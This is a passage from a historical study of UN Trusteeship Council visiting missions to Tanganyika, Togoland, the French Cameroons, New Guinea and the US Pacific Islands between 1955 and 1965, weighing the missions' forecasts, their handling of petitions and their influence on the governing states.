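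A year later the Council adopted part of the mission's idea. On 2 April 1956, over the opposition of Britain and Belgium, it approved a report on Tanganyika that recommended intermediate target dates but not a date for self-government itself. It did the same for Ruanda-Urundi. The United States had proposed that Britain consider whether it could set dates for particular advances, such as widening the vote or giving the legislature more power, and that it be free to change them. An American, Benjamin Gerig, chaired the drafting committee on Tanganyika.

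### Sears and Washington

American diplomatic papers show that the change between 1955 and 1956 owed a lot to Sears. He was President of the Council in 1956, so Gerig spoke for the United States. In *Letter From the Representative at the Trusteeship Council (Sears)*, Sears warned Francis Wilcox, an Assistant Secretary of State, that the British and Belgian embassies might protest. He admitted that he had "initiated and strongly urged" the American position from the start.

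Sears also maintained that he had acted under "virtual instructions". The State Department's briefing book told the delegation to support target dates for intermediate goals in territories where such dates were "realistic", and in practice Sears decided whether they were realistic in Tanganyika. He could fairly reply that the proposal was tiny. As an example, he suggested adding perhaps three or more Africans to the Legislative Council after three years. The British delegate had still opposed it "almost angrily". Sears thought this a little unbecoming of a country that was doing so much for self-government elsewhere, and wrote that its Colonial Office treated timetables as a "sacrosanct subject".

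Sears was motivated partly by American interests. After touring much of Africa in late 1955, he told the Secretary of State in *Memorandum From the Representative at the Trusteeship Council (Sears)* that the most stubborn white settlers were creating a racial quarrel from which the Soviet Union could profit. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, forwarded the memorandum in February 1956 and defended Sears. Lodge wrote that Sears might have annoyed a few "hard-shelled colonialists" but had made the United States many friends among Africans, who had the future in front of them.

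Sears also reported in the memorandum that a British Royal Commission on East Africa had gone much further in 1955 than his own mission, and had been "fundamentally more revolutionary" in its support for Africans. He was hardly a neutral judge, but if he was right, Britain's indignation in 1955 had something to do with who was giving the advice. Kenya's Deputy Governor had also told him that self-government there could possibly come considerably sooner than within the next generation. Kenya had a much larger settler population than Tanganyika, and Grattan-Bellew had described it as far more advanced. Still, a senior British official had privately made the kind of guess that Britain refused to make in New York.

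Sears's conduct is some evidence that members could act as individuals, as the Council's rules intended. In 1954 he signed a proposal that his government rejected before the full Council a few months later. Reid's dissent matched his government's views, and Jaipal defended the report as his delegation's view. The mission's majority therefore depended on the one member whose vote differed from his government's position.

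### Independence in 1961

Tanganyika became independent on 9 December 1961, with Nyerere as prime minister. This was less than seven years after the mission's report came out and earlier than any estimate given to the Council.

| Who | Estimate in early 1955 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the mission | 20 to 25 years | 1975 to 1980 |
| Grattan-Bellew for Britain | Not ready in 20 to 25 years | Later than the mission's date |
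| Bargues of France | Perhaps 25 years, on an optimistic view | About 1980 |
| Liu of China | Very probably within the mission's period | By 1980 |
| Tarazi of Syria | 20 to 25 years, which he called "more than reasonable" | By 1980 |
| Outcome | Under 7 years | 1961 |

Even the ten-year wait that the impatient Africans in Ryckmans's example wanted would have put independence in 1965, four years after it came. The mission's forecast was too long by a factor of about three, and Britain's was even further off. British officials had far more experience of Tanganyika than the four visitors could gain on one trip, but they used it mainly to list what the territory lacked. The numbers of graduates, doctors and officials grew slowly, as Britain had expected, but this did not hold back independence.

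Jaipal came closest to seeing why the majority's date was too late. He asked Grattan-Bellew whether self-government in West Africa would create a demand for faster change in Tanganyika, and Grattan-Bellew found it difficult to answer. Jaipal told the Council that political advances elsewhere in Africa were bound to have repercussions there. This outside influence probably mattered more than the supply of trained officials, but the majority did not allow nearly enough for it when they set their date.

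On a three-year rotation, at least six more missions would have visited Tanganyika before 1975. Only two regular missions followed, and the UN issued their reports in December 1957 (United Nations (1957)) and May 1960 (United Nations (1960)). Tanganyika became independent less than nineteen months after the second report.

### Whether inspectors should name a date

The mission's forecast was bad, but the mission was not necessarily wrong to make one. Nobody at the time had a better figure, and Britain, the government most able to produce one, had ignored the Assembly's request. Britain could have answered the mission with its own estimate, as Jaipal urged. Because the mission named a figure, Britain had to say publicly that Tanganyika would not be ready by 1980, which was more than anyone had got from it by complaining that it had no plan.

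But White's warning looks much better after 1961 than it did in 1955. If Britain had accepted the proposal and announced self-government for 1975, it could have answered TANU's 1960 request for independence by saying that the UN's own inspectors had thought fifteen more years necessary. TANU would then have had to argue against a date that its supporters had won for it. The mission's clause on revision would have helped, though Britain had already told the Council that timetables were hard to alter. Even if Britain refused to set a date mostly so that it could go slowly, the refusal also left it free to go faster.

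A further problem is that nobody can inspect a target twenty years away. The 1957 mission could not have said whether Britain was on course for 1975 without making its own guess about what should have happened by 1957. Intermediate dates are easier to check. If Britain had promised three more African seats within three years, the next mission could have counted them. The proposal the Council adopted in 1956 was much more modest than the mission's, and Sears defended it to Washington as nothing startling, but it suited a system in which inspectors returned every three years.

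## West Africa, 1955: unscheduled visits and people the mission would not hear

Inspectors who visit every three years may miss urgent events. Late in 1954 the General Assembly asked for a quick study of Togoland's future, and in May 1955 riots broke out in the French Cameroons. West Africa was already due for a regular mission in 1955, so inspectors reached both places within months. France, which governed part of each, refused a special mission to Togoland. In the Cameroons it dissolved three political organisations shortly before the regular mission arrived, and the mission declined to accept letters sent through those organisations.

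### A special mission that France would not accept

Britain governed its part of Togoland together with the neighbouring Gold Coast, which was close to independence. The people of British Togoland would therefore soon have to choose between joining the Gold Coast and seeking unification with French Togoland. In resolution 860 (IX), the General Assembly asked the Trusteeship Council to send a special mission to both parts of Togoland and to report in time for the Assembly's next session, in autumn 1955.

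Early that year El Salvador, India and Syria proposed that one mission carry out the Assembly's study and the usual three-yearly inspection as separate tasks. France's delegate replied that his government could not agree to a special mission, because Article 87(c) of the Charter allowed the Council to send only periodic ones. But a periodic mission was due in French Togoland that year, and France would let it make the study as part of its normal work.

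France did not need to argue that the Charter permitted only periodic visits. Rule 97 already made special investigations depend on the governing state's consent, so France could have refused. If its argument were right, the Council could not have held a special inquiry even with that consent, and the rule would have had no use. Article 87(d) also allows "other actions" in keeping with the trusteeship agreements. Still, the drafters had chosen the word "periodic", and a state that had accepted regular inspection could reasonably object to extra visits whenever a majority in the Assembly was worried.

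The three sponsors rewrote their draft to meet France's objection, and the Council passed it by 11 votes to none with one abstention. The new text assigned the Assembly's study to a single mission and postponed the mission's ordinary terms of reference to the Council's next session. According to the United Nations study of the Council's practice up to 1956, the mission "cannot be described as a special mission".

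The mission's four members spent 19 days in French Togoland, 16 in British Togoland and 10 in the Gold Coast. They received more than 200,000 communications, most of them slogans and statements of opinion about Togoland's future. They treated nearly all of these as information for their own use and forwarded fewer than 100 to the Secretary-General as petitions.

The mission's special report, which drew conclusions about both territories, came before the Council in November 1955. France, which had admitted the mission on its own terms, commented on the report but maintained that it was not an Administering Authority directly concerned. According to the United Nations' *Index to Proceedings of the Trusteeship Council* (1956), the Council adopted a resolution from India and the United States by 9 votes to none, with three abstentions, and its own report to the Assembly by 8 to none, with four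 abstentions.

The compromise had few drawbacks in 1955, since the Assembly got its study on time from people who had seen both territories, but it worked only because a visit was already due.

### No inspection on demand

The Council never used its rule on special investigations in the years that followed. Neither the United Nations study of the late 1950s nor its successor, which runs to 1966, records a mission under the rule. By 1966 only three trust territories were left.

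The Council continued to attach special questions to regular missions instead, as it did with the Cameroons mission of 1958 and the Samoan mission of 1959. Early in 1960 it told the next East African mission to investigate the conditions and causes of disturbances in Ruanda-Urundi. This was the nearest it came to an emergency inquiry, though the region was already due for a visit that year.

France's own position on unscheduled visits also changed in 1957, mostly because it now had something to gain from one. At its invitation, the Assembly decided that January to send a commission to French Togoland to examine how the territory's new statute was working. Later that year the Assembly elected a commissioner to supervise the April 1958 elections there. Neither visit was periodic. The Council exercised its powers under Article 87 on the Assembly's authority, so it is hard to see how the Council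 could be limited to periodic visits and the Assembly not, though France could say that its 1955 objection concerned only the Council.

The Council could have got round the problem by calling an early visit "periodic", since the three-year interval was only a custom. In 1961 it sent a mission to the Pacific Islands only two years after the last. For any visit, though, it had to agree the date with the host, and a government in a crisis could always ask for a later date.

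The timing of an inspection therefore depended on the schedule of regular missions and on the host. If the Cameroons riots had broken out a year later, in May 1956, no regular mission would have been due until 1958. France had just shown that it opposed special missions.

### The riots and the ban

The Union des Populations du Cameroun (UPC), founded in Douala in 1948, wanted the British and French Cameroons to unite and become independent. It had taken its case to the UN, and its general secretary, Um Nyobé, flew home from there in March 1955. The party's chairman complained in a telegram, which the UN summarized for its petitions committee, that the French had summoned Um Nyobé to court on his arrival to stop him reporting on his trip. The chairman claimed that more than 50,000 people attended a protest meeting the next day.

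From 22 to 30 May, police and demonstrators clashed in Douala, Yaoundé and several other towns. The University of Central Arkansas' online chronology *British/French Cameroon (1948-1961)* puts the death toll at 26. On 13 July, France dissolved the UPC by decree, along with its youth and women's organisations, the JDC and UDEFEC.

On 8 July, five days before the ban, the Council adopted the resolution that sent the mission, according to the caption of the United Nations photograph *UN Mission Visits French Cameroons*. The timing alone does not show that the mission prompted the ban, since France had known since early in the year that a mission was coming, and the riots gave it a reason to act. But whatever France intended, the largest source of complaints about its rule had been outlawed by the time the inspectors landed.

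Max Dorsinville of Haiti led the mission, with Robert Scheyven of Belgium, Hsi-Kun Yang of China and Edward Mulcahy of the United States. They left in October 1955 and were away for 66 days, 32 of them in the French Cameroons.

### 35,000 letters

The mission declined to receive communications addressed to it through the dissolved organisations, apparently because of their legal status, which is how the United Nations study identifies the refused letters. These letters later reached UN headquarters in New York, mostly in large packages. The mission accepted other letters but had too many to look at individually. It took their contents into account "to some extent" in its report.

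The second group is easier to excuse. The two groups came to about 35,000 communications, and reading them all during its stay in the French territory would have required the mission to get through more than a thousand a day while touring the country. But the number of letters does not explain the refusal, since the Togoland mission had accepted more than 200,000 a few weeks earlier, when it did not have to ask whether the senders' organisations were legal.

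Since the Secretariat could not process so many letters in the usual way, the Secretary-General asked the Council early in 1956 what to do. The Council appointed a committee of one Australian and one Indian member, who went through the letters twice with the Secretariat's help. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Final report of the Committee on Communications from the Cameroons* (1956), dated 4 June, gives the results.

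| Group of letters | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All communications counted | 33,026 | Most dealt with as general questions |
| Specific or personal complaints | 629 | Examined one by one |
| Of these: vague, trivial or untraceable | 123 | Set aside |
| Of these: claims for lost property | 364 | Circulated as petitions |
| Of these: relatives killed, wounded, jailed or missing | 60 | Circulated as petitions |
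| Of these: other requests and complaints | 82 | Circulated as petitions |

The Council treated 506 of the letters, about 1.5 per cent, as petitions needing individual answers. Most of the rest asked for unification and independence, complained about the May events and the ban, or supported the French administration. The Council took the political letters into account when it next examined the territory. In response to letters about the May events, it reaffirmed its March resolution on similar petitions.

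Some of the 506 contained details an inspector could use. A planter from Loum, a town in the Mungo region, wrote that soldiers from Chad had searched him on the road on 29 May and taken 70,300 francs, three machetes and a penknife. A joiner listed his wife's belongings, down to twenty chickens, and said she had died in the May events. Others gave the number of rooms in a burnt hut or of metal sheets on its roof. Of the 364 property claims, 235 came from Mungo, which alone would have been a good reason to stop there and look.

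The claims needed checking. One trader wanted about nine million francs, and another petitioner's total had been changed by hand from 150,730 francs to 500,655 without explanation. Several petitioners blamed "the colonialists and their lackeys" in identical words, which suggests that someone helped write the letters, but one carpenter blamed "the Cameroons Movement". Two delegates in New York could only sort the letters into categories, while four visitors with a list of names could have gone to Loum and asked the neighbours which huts had stood there in May.

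Several of the Loum letters date from August and September 1955, before the mission set out. One came from a UDEFEC member in hiding, who signed with a thumbprint and had also forwarded her committee's wishes about the mission's itinerary. She was trying to influence where the inspectors went, which petitioners in New Guinea hardly ever did.

Becoming petitions did not guarantee the 506 an answer on the merits. They joined a backlog, which the Council set up another committee to re-sort in 1957. Of the 1,131 waiting petitions, 1,068 concerned the French Cameroons. The committee kept only 173 for full examination. It found 547 inadmissible under a rule that excluded petitions about court judgments and disputes the governing state's courts could decide, and the Council agreed early in 1958. Many of the property claims were probably among the 547, since a court can hear a demand for compensation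 from the administration. If so, people who had written to UN inspectors about French troops learned more than two years later that they should have gone to a French court.

### Answering people who no longer existed in law

The ban also complicated the handling of petitions that had reached New York in the normal way. According to the United Nations record, the chairman of the petitions committee said the UN had been "deluged" by the dissolved organisations and their political opponents. The committee's draft resolutions usually began by drawing the petitioner's attention to the governing state's reply, but some members now argued that the Council could not communicate with bodies that had lost their legal standing. On Belgium's proposal, the committee voted 4 to 2 in case after case to leave the petitioners out and simply note France's observations.

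The rules required the Secretary-General to tell petitioners what the Council had done, but the post office kept returning his letters to the organisations as undeliverable. France's delegate suggested writing to the individuals who had signed the petitions, India's delegate supported him, and the Secretary-General did so. This was sensible because it treated a petition as coming from the people who signed it, whatever had happened to their party.

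The Council was less flexible about hearings. At the same session, early in 1956, three political organisations from the French Cameroons asked to send representatives. The Council refused by 7 votes to 5 with two abstentions, because France had dissolved the organisations and declared them illegal. A year earlier it had told three other petitioners from the territory to take their grievances to the next visiting mission, but that mission did not accept the UPC's letter.

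The Council did hear other petitioners from the French Cameroons in the summer of 1956 and made recommendations to France as a result. The General Assembly was more willing to listen. The UN General Assembly's *638th Meeting* (1957) lists a hearing on the territory before the Assembly's Fourth Committee, which dealt with trusteeship. In November 1958 the Council turned down three more requests for hearings, partly because the Fourth Committee had already heard the petitioners at length.

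Meanwhile France had stopped answering some petitions, telling the UN that it could not consider a document from a banned organisation or from "a person claiming to belong to" one. In December 1957 Britain adopted a similar policy for the British Cameroons, refusing to comment on petitions dated after 30 May of that year from UPC members or branches. As a result, the Council left 82 petitions unexamined at its session in early 1958, and another 59 in 1959. It responded by reporting the facts to the Assembly.

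France's 1956 proposal had distinguished the signatory from the party, but its later policy did not. Under that policy, a farmer who complained about his hut would get no answer if he mentioned that he belonged to the UPC.

### The case for the ban

The Council debated conditions in the territory on 23 March 1956 (UN Trusteeship Council, *693rd Meeting*, 1956). Walker of Australia made the strongest case for France. He said that the UPC had organised armed attacks on members of rival groups and on government buildings, and that France had been lenient with ordinary participants. Other parties that shared the UPC's main aims were legal, so people could still pursue those aims lawfully. He was also disturbed that the UPC had misused the UN's name and flag.

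Scheyven, who had been on the mission, spoke for Belgium and considered the UPC a small party, notable mainly for how many petitions it sent. Its leaflets had told people that the security forces in a trust territory were not allowed to use firearms, and would fire only blanks if they did. He also cited a UPC leaflet from the time of the mission's arrival and a speaker's advice on how to behave in front of the visitors, both of which the mission had printed in the annexes to its report.

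If those accounts are accurate, the mission had some reason to be careful. People may have died because they believed the guns were loaded with blanks. If the mission had accepted parcels from the party soon afterwards, the party could have boasted about it in a country where it already claimed to act in the UN's name. The letters were also poor evidence of public opinion, because a well-organised party can collect thousands of signatures on the same demand.

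But these are reasons to read the letters sceptically, which a mission can do without accepting the sender's politics. Scheyven also told the Council that nobody had produced evidence for the UPC's allegations, but his mission had refused the party's mail. The mission's report quoted the UPC's propaganda, but the letters sent through the party were still in packages, and the two-member committee did not finish with them until June.

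Grubyakov of the Soviet Union said in the debate that it had been impossible to get a clear and objective picture of the May events because the mission had not studied all the written communications it received about them. He thought France had banned the UPC out of fear of the independence movement, and he described the violence as demonstrations and minor activities that followed earlier arrests and prohibitions. His description played down the riots a good deal, but his complaint about the evidence was correct.

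Other critics avoided choosing between the two accounts. The Burmese delegate, U Than Hla, attributed the riots to discontent among many politically conscious people, though only a small share of the population had taken part. Asha of Syria argued that modest reforms at the right time could prevent bloodshed, and regretted that France's written reply to the mission had not arrived in time for the debate.

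At its previous meeting the Council had already adopted the resolution that, in Walker's words, left "no doubt in the minds of most of the members" about who was responsible for the riots. He said the information from France's special representative had made this quite clear. So the Council relied on France for its account of the violence that justified the ban, and the ban was then a reason not to hear the people most likely to dispute that account.

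The France Cameroon Commission, a later joint inquiry by historians, describes French political, diplomatic, police and judicial repression of the UPC and its two affiliates that intensified after the ban. These findings are a reason not to rely on France's account alone, though they do not show that the UPC was blameless in May 1955.

### Who decides which organisations exist

France was entitled to keep order in the Cameroons, which could include banning a violent party, and a visiting mission could not overrule the decree. But a ban on the party's activities there did not obviously settle whether a UN mission could open an envelope from it. Anyone had the right to petition, and nothing in the Council's practice in its first years had made legal registration a condition. Under that practice, members of a dissolved party had the same standing as any other petitioner.

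The British Cameroons show how odd the mission's test was. UPC leaders had fled there, and a map published by Éduscol, a French education ministry site, marks the party's exile in the south of the territory from May 1955 to July 1957. Britain did not cut off the UPC's petitions until the middle of 1957. So in late 1955 the same four inspectors visited one territory where the party was banned and another where it was still active. If legal status decided whose letters they could take, they could accept the party's letters on one side of the border but not the other.

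A petition in the United Nations records, sent from Victoria on the British side, argued that Cameroon was an international trust territory and not a French colony, as the French government claimed. This was a fair legal point where petitions were concerned. In an ordinary colony, the government would have had the final say on which organisations were lawful, but France had agreed to outside supervision in the Cameroons, and the supervisors were supposed to examine, among other things, its treatment of political opponents.

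A host that can decide who may speak to inspectors can suppress a complaint, even unintentionally, by dissolving the organisation that makes it. British officials in Tanganyika had closed some of TANU's branches, but France banned an entire organisation, and the mission and then a majority of the Council applied the ban for France. Only the dissolved bodies and their supporters were likely to complain about the dissolution itself.

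The mission could have accepted every letter without acknowledging any of the organisations, and followed up a sample of the personal complaints on the spot. This would have taken some of its 32 days but required no special powers or extra consent from France. The UPC might have claimed a victory, but the mission could have published what it found at Loum, including whether any of the alleged huts had never existed.

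The copy of a petition that went to the local authorities could have told the police where to look for a hunted party member. A mission might have refused such letters to protect its informants, but there is no sign that this one did. In any case, letters sent through the petitions procedure in New York also went to the governing state for comment.

The French Cameroons became independent on 1 January 1960. The Council then decided that no further action was necessary on the pending petitions, which included 95 individual complaints and 1,948 petitions on general questions.

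## New Guinea, 1962: a critical report and the parliament that followed

By July 1962, after others had gained independence, only three trust territories remained: New Guinea, Nauru and the US-run Pacific Islands. Australia governed New Guinea together with Papua, a neighbouring Australian territory outside the trusteeship system. That summer a visiting mission led by Sir Hugh Foot of the United Kingdom recommended that Australia set up a single elected parliament for both by the end of 1963. An elected House of Assembly met in June 1964. However, Australia could show that it had been planning elections before the mission arrived.

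### Thirty-six days and new instructions

Foot, a former governor of Cyprus, travelled with Carlos Salamanca of Bolivia, A. B. Bhadkamkar of India and Dalmas Nucker of the United States. Nucker had recently been High Commissioner of the Pacific Islands, and Salamanca had chaired the mission that inspected the islands in 1961.

Foot told the UN Trusteeship Council's *1194th meeting* (1962) that the mission's members had spent two months in New Guinea. The United Nations study of the Council's practice lists 49 days for the whole trip, including 36 in New Guinea and 4 in Nauru. The 36 days were only one more than the 1956 mission had spent in New Guinea.

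The 1962 mission had different instructions, though. In December 1960 the General Assembly had adopted a declaration on granting independence to colonial countries, and from 1962 the Council told its missions to pay special attention to that declaration. By then, all the African trust territories except Ruanda-Urundi had left trusteeship. These changes probably explain much of the report's urgency, because the members heard little demand for self-government on their tour.

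According to McCarthy, Australia's special representative, the mission's members travelled from one end of the territory to the other and found none of the political demands they had met elsewhere. The inhabitants of Samoa, Tanganyika and the Cameroons had asked for self-government, but in New Guinea the mission proposed a parliament that few people seem to have asked for. Foot argued that a parliament would help to create public opinion as well as express it. The 1947 mission to Samoa had similarly argued that people learn to govern by governing. The argument is reasonable, but it meant that the proposal rested more on the members' judgement than on what New Guineans had told them.

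New Guinea had hundreds of languages, which made it hard to find out what people wanted. The 1965 mission relied on public meetings, and Foot's probably did much the same. Language was also a barrier in New York, where Australia brought two New Guineans as advisers. One, Sigob, was an elected member of the Legislative Council, which made laws for both territories. He answered delegates in Melanesian Pidgin, and the other adviser, Mulas, interpreted. Mulas was a medical practitioner in the public health service, so the delegates heard Sigob through an employee of the government they were examining. This does not seem to have inhibited Sigob, who told them he fully agreed with the mission that the Council needed more indigenous members.

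### Three recommendations and one date

The report, published by the United Nations (1962) on 22 June, is 104 pages long. Its conclusions were unanimous, unlike those on Tanganyika in 1954, and Foot reduced them to three:

- The World Bank should carry out a full economic survey.
- New Guineans should go on from secondary school to university.
- A single representative parliament should bring the scattered peoples together as a nation.

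The mission wanted the parliament and its two other proposals in effect by 31 December 1963, about eighteen months away. Salamanca later conceded that the parliament could come sooner than the other two.

The Legislative Council had 37 members. Only six were elected indigenous members, and people did not vote for them directly. McCarthy explained the system at the UN Trusteeship Council's *1196th meeting* (1962). In each of six electorates, local councils and other organised groups sent representatives to a central meeting, which chose the member by secret ballot. Sigob had won by 31 votes in a meeting of 71 voters. About 500,000 people had taken some part in choosing the representatives. The mission thought the electorates were much too big for anyone to feel directly represented, and it wanted the people to elect members themselves, which would require far more than six indigenous seats.

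The mission also described the government as over-centralized and over-complicated. It feared that Australia was building a bureaucracy that Papua and New Guinea could never afford. The territory had about 4,500 Australian officials, and external aid paid for £17 million to £18 million of a total budget of £25 million or £26 million. McCarthy replied that a complex territory needed a complex administration. This did not address the cost, especially as he expected the aid to increase.

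India's delegate, Kidwai, cited two further findings. The highest post any New Guinean held was cadet patrol officer, a trainee for the job of running a district on the ground, and non-indigenous growers produced 80 per cent of the cash crops. McCarthy doubted the 80 per cent and referred the delegates to his own figures, in which indigenous growers produced a quarter of the copra and cocoa exports and half of the coffee. Because there was far more copra than coffee, his figures put the non-indigenous share of the three crops at about 75 per cent by weight, close to the mission's figure.

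The report was friendly on other subjects. The mission called Australia's past policy on acquiring land "sound in principle and well justified by results". According to McCarthy, it also described the disappearance of social discrimination as a feature of contemporary New Guinea. He was picking the passages that suited him, and Australia still had discriminatory laws to repeal, including those on alcohol. Still, the mission seems to have objected much more to Australia's pace than to its intentions.

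### What Australia said it was already doing

McCarthy could not accept or reject the date. He had left Australia two weeks before the debate, when his government had not yet received the report. He argued instead that the government had anticipated many of the recommendations, and he had a good deal of evidence:

| Subject | Australian steps before the report |
|---|---|
| Elections | Decision in early 1961 to move towards universal suffrage; committee set up in October 1961 to prepare a common electoral roll within six years |
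| Constitution | Select Committee of the Legislative Council, with two officials, two indigenous and two non-indigenous elected members |
| Economic survey | Contacts with the World Bank, whose representatives had visited twice |
| Higher education | Plans for an administrative college in 1963 and a university college by 1966 |
| Discrimination | Repeal of discriminatory laws, already well advanced |

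McCarthy's main argument for caution was that New Guinea had no national consciousness to build on. Before the Australians came, it had never been under one government, and many of its peoples had been at war with one another. He also passed on the Minister for Territories' question of how the territory could govern itself before it could support itself, but said this did not need an immediate answer.

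Corner of New Zealand argued the opposite, that political advancement was often the best way to overcome economic obstacles. McCarthy agreed that political and economic advancement could not be separated. The mission had called the economic obstacles probably the greatest of all, but had not treated them as a reason to delay the parliament. If it had, Australia could have postponed elections for as long as the territory needed its money, and nobody expected that need to end soon.

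### The Council endorses, but does not insist

The Council voted on 20 July, four weeks after the date of the report and without a considered reply from Australia. Britain had complained of similar haste over Tanganyika in 1949. The record of the UN Trusteeship Council's *1202nd (closing) meeting* (1962) shows that every state present except Australia agreed with the mission about the parliament but that they differed on how firmly to press for it.

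A drafting committee had proposed that the Council "note" the recommendation. At the Soviet Union's suggestion, the Council changed this to "endorses" and adopted the paragraph by 8 votes to none, with Australia abstaining. It also approved the mission's view on the time limit. But when the Soviet delegate, Oberemko, proposed that Australia should "implement" the plan instead of giving it "serious consideration", the Council tied 2 to 2, then rejected the change by 4 votes to 3 on a second ballot.

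Foot voted against "implement", although ten days earlier he had told the Council that it would be a great mistake not to put the recommendations into effect at once. He now said that he would have preferred the drafting committee's original wording throughout, which was weaker still. The United States, represented by Nucker, also voted against "implement". Both may have thought a polite request more likely to succeed, or been reluctant to give orders to another governing state. Salamanca, the third member of the mission in the room, voted for "implement".

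Oberemko also wanted the Council to demand immediate application of the Assembly's declaration on independence. Salamanca asked him who Australia would transfer power to, since a representative parliament would take at least a year to form. The Council rejected the Soviet amendment by 5 votes to 2.

Hood of Australia objected to the word "parliament", saying the Council had used terms such as "legislative assembly" for other territories. Salamanca answered that the mission had in mind a body from which a government could eventually emerge, as in the British tradition. Nucker was more relaxed and said the mission had chosen the word because New Guineans and Australians knew it.

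### Sixty-four seats

In 1963 the Australian Parliament passed an Act creating the new legislature, the House of Assembly. Voters elected it early in 1964, and it first met on 8 June, a little over five months after the mission's target date. The next visiting mission's *Report on New Guinea* (United Nations, 1965) describes the House's composition.

| | Legislative Council, 1962 | House of Assembly, 1965 |
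|---|---|---|
| Members | 37 | 64 |
| Elected seats for indigenous people | 6 | 44, open to all candidates |
| Voters | Representatives of councils and other groups | All adults, on a common roll |
| Indigenous members of the Administrator's Council, which advised the head of the administration | 1 | 5 |
| Laws | Need assent of the Administrator or Governor-General | The same |

The other twenty members of the House were ten appointed officials and ten non-indigenous people elected by all the voters. New Guinea had about 16,500 non-indigenous inhabitants in 1965 and more than 1.5 million indigenous ones, so the ten reserved seats overrepresented a small minority. The House also fell short of Salamanca's idea of a parliament that could produce a government, because the Administrator still ran the executive.

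### Cause or confirmation

Australia's claim to have decided first is correct on the principle that New Guineans should elect their legislature. It had chosen universal suffrage in early 1961, before the UN Trusteeship Council adopted the *Terms of reference of the United Nations periodic Visiting Mission* (1961) that July, so the mission did not have to persuade it on this point.

The timing suggests that the mission sped up the creation of the House. "Within six years" of October 1961 allowed Australia to wait until late 1967, but the House met more than three years before that, and the Act followed the report by about a year at most. However, six years was a maximum, and the Select Committee was already at work and might have recommended elections in 1964 without Foot's advice.

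Australia's earlier steps may also have been influenced by the UN. Its decision on suffrage came within months of the Assembly's declaration on independence. The committee on the electoral roll began work three months after the Council had settled the mission's instructions, and a visit was already expected under the usual three-year rotation. As in Samoa in 1947, a government expecting criticism had a reason to start early, though there is no direct evidence that Australia was thinking this way.

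The 1965 mission correctly noted that the 1962 mission had recommended the House, but this does not prove that the recommendation led to its creation. Australia had probably already decided to create the House, and the 1962 mission brought it forward, perhaps by one to three years. The clearest sign of the mission's influence is a much smaller change. McCarthy told the Council that, following the mission's suggestions, the Minister had ordered officials to select promising boys and girls for secondary school and university. Only about thirty New Guineans were then in higher education in Australia.

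Foot's date was easier for a government to accept than the 1954 timetable for Tanganyika because it was near, it applied to a specific step, and Australia had already agreed to that step. The next inspectors could also check whether Australia had met it.

### The inspectors return

The 1965 mission had new members, from France, Liberia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It held 38 public meetings and 27 meetings with particular groups during its 31 days in New Guinea. Three Australian officials accompanied it. Another mission visited in 1968, and the United Nations (1968) published its report that year.

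By 1965 the World Bank had completed its survey, and the mission devoted a chapter to the Currie Report on education. The university was still a plan, and New Guineans disagreed about it. Matthias Toliman, an elected member of the House, thought it better to send the first 200 students abroad, while a teacher feared that a local university's standards would be too low. Complaints of unequal treatment also continued. One group pointed out that Chinese and mixed-race residents could now become Australian citizens but New Guineans could not.

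The mission praised Australian officials warmly and thought most were working in good faith. But it said that serious development had begun only after 1946, though Australia had held New Guinea since 1920. It urged the administration to give up its "direct and paternalistic" methods, guide people instead of ordering them about, and give the emerging elite real responsibility.

The House made one part of the inspectors' work easier, because in 1965 they could talk to elected legislators. Tanganyika had none in 1954. Not all of the legislators wanted rapid self-government. Toliman warned against pushing it on people who were not ready, though he wanted the UN to keep an "even pressure" on Australia to transfer powers to the House. Donald Barrett, who held one of the seats reserved for non-indigenous members, wanted target dates and far greater responsibilities for indigenous people at once.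 About 400 women at Vunamami told the mission that they feared chaos if self-government came too quickly.

The mission concluded that New Guineans urgently wanted schools and economic development but were generally very reluctant to take responsibility. This supports McCarthy's description of public opinion in 1962. It does not show that he was right about the pace, because the people who told the mission they were unready had spent their lives under the kind of administration that the mission thought was holding them back.

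### Buka and New Hanover

Inspectors did less well at checking whether trouble at the time of one visit had ended by the next. In February 1962, on Buka Island, police tried to arrest members of the Hahalis Welfare Society who refused to pay a personal tax. Seventy-one people were hurt in the fighting and 461 later appeared in court. McCarthy blamed cult beliefs and said people found the idea of taxation hard to grasp. He also pointed out that the Council itself had repeatedly recommended the tax. The Soviet delegate thought the islanders doubted that Australia could improve their lives. The 1965 mission visited eight of the nine districts, missing only Bougainville, which included Buka, although its report has a section on that district.

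The mission did go to New Hanover, where a similar dispute had begun. During the 1964 election, 300 to 400 islanders had said they would vote only for the American President, Lyndon Johnson, and only a quarter of registered voters cast a valid vote. That September a crowd attacked police accompanying tax collectors, injuring twelve men. Officials treated the movement as a "cargo cult", a name for movements whose followers expected wealth to arrive from outside by supernatural means.

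About 300 people met the mission there. Their spokesmen complained that the co-operatives and local councils had never done what people had been promised, and said they would not pay taxes to councils that produced no results. The American member, Dwight Dickinson, told them the United States could not govern them. Nathaniel Eastman of Liberia then asked whether they would make a fresh start if the administration forgot the past and perhaps showed clemency to those in prison or hiding in the bush. A spokesman said that was for the people to decide.

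The council's president blamed the islanders for most of the failures. But he also said that officials had planned a technical school for the area and built it elsewhere because of the trouble over the election. So the complaints were partly about services that an inspector could check. The members had landed shortly before noon, and they left as soon as the meeting ended because bad weather was coming and the journey back was long.

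## The US Pacific Islands: inspection where areas could be closed for security

The Pacific Islands trust territory had fewer than a hundred habitable islands, spread over an area of ocean about the size of the continental United States. The United States governed it from 1947 under an agreement that let it close any part for security reasons. It closed Eniwetok and Bikini atolls to UN missions so that it could test nuclear weapons there. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reportedly ran a secret training base on Saipan in the 1950s, while missions continued to visit.

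### The strategic area and Article 13

Article 83 of the Charter made the Security Council responsible for any trust territory designated as a strategic area. The Security Council had to use the Trusteeship Council's help on political, economic, social and educational matters, but "without prejudice to security considerations". The United States, which had captured the islands from Japan, was the only governing state to ask for the strategic designation.

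The UN Security Council's *Trusteeship Agreement for the Former Japanese Mandated Islands* came into force on 18 July 1947. It entitled the United States to build bases and station forces in the islands, according to the online encyclopedia Guampedia's article *Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands in Guam*. Article 13 of the agreement applied the Charter's provisions on annual reports, petitions and visits to the whole territory, except that the United States "may determine the extent of their applicability" in any area it specified as closed for security reasons. Article 13 set no time limit and did not require the Security Council's consent, so the United States could decide which places to close and how much supervision to allow there.

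The American representative told the Security Council that this was more supervision than the Charter required for a strategic area, according to the United Nations' *Article 83*, a study of the Security and Trusteeship Councils' practice up to the mid-1950s. He had a point, since the Charter does not expressly provide for missions to strategic areas.

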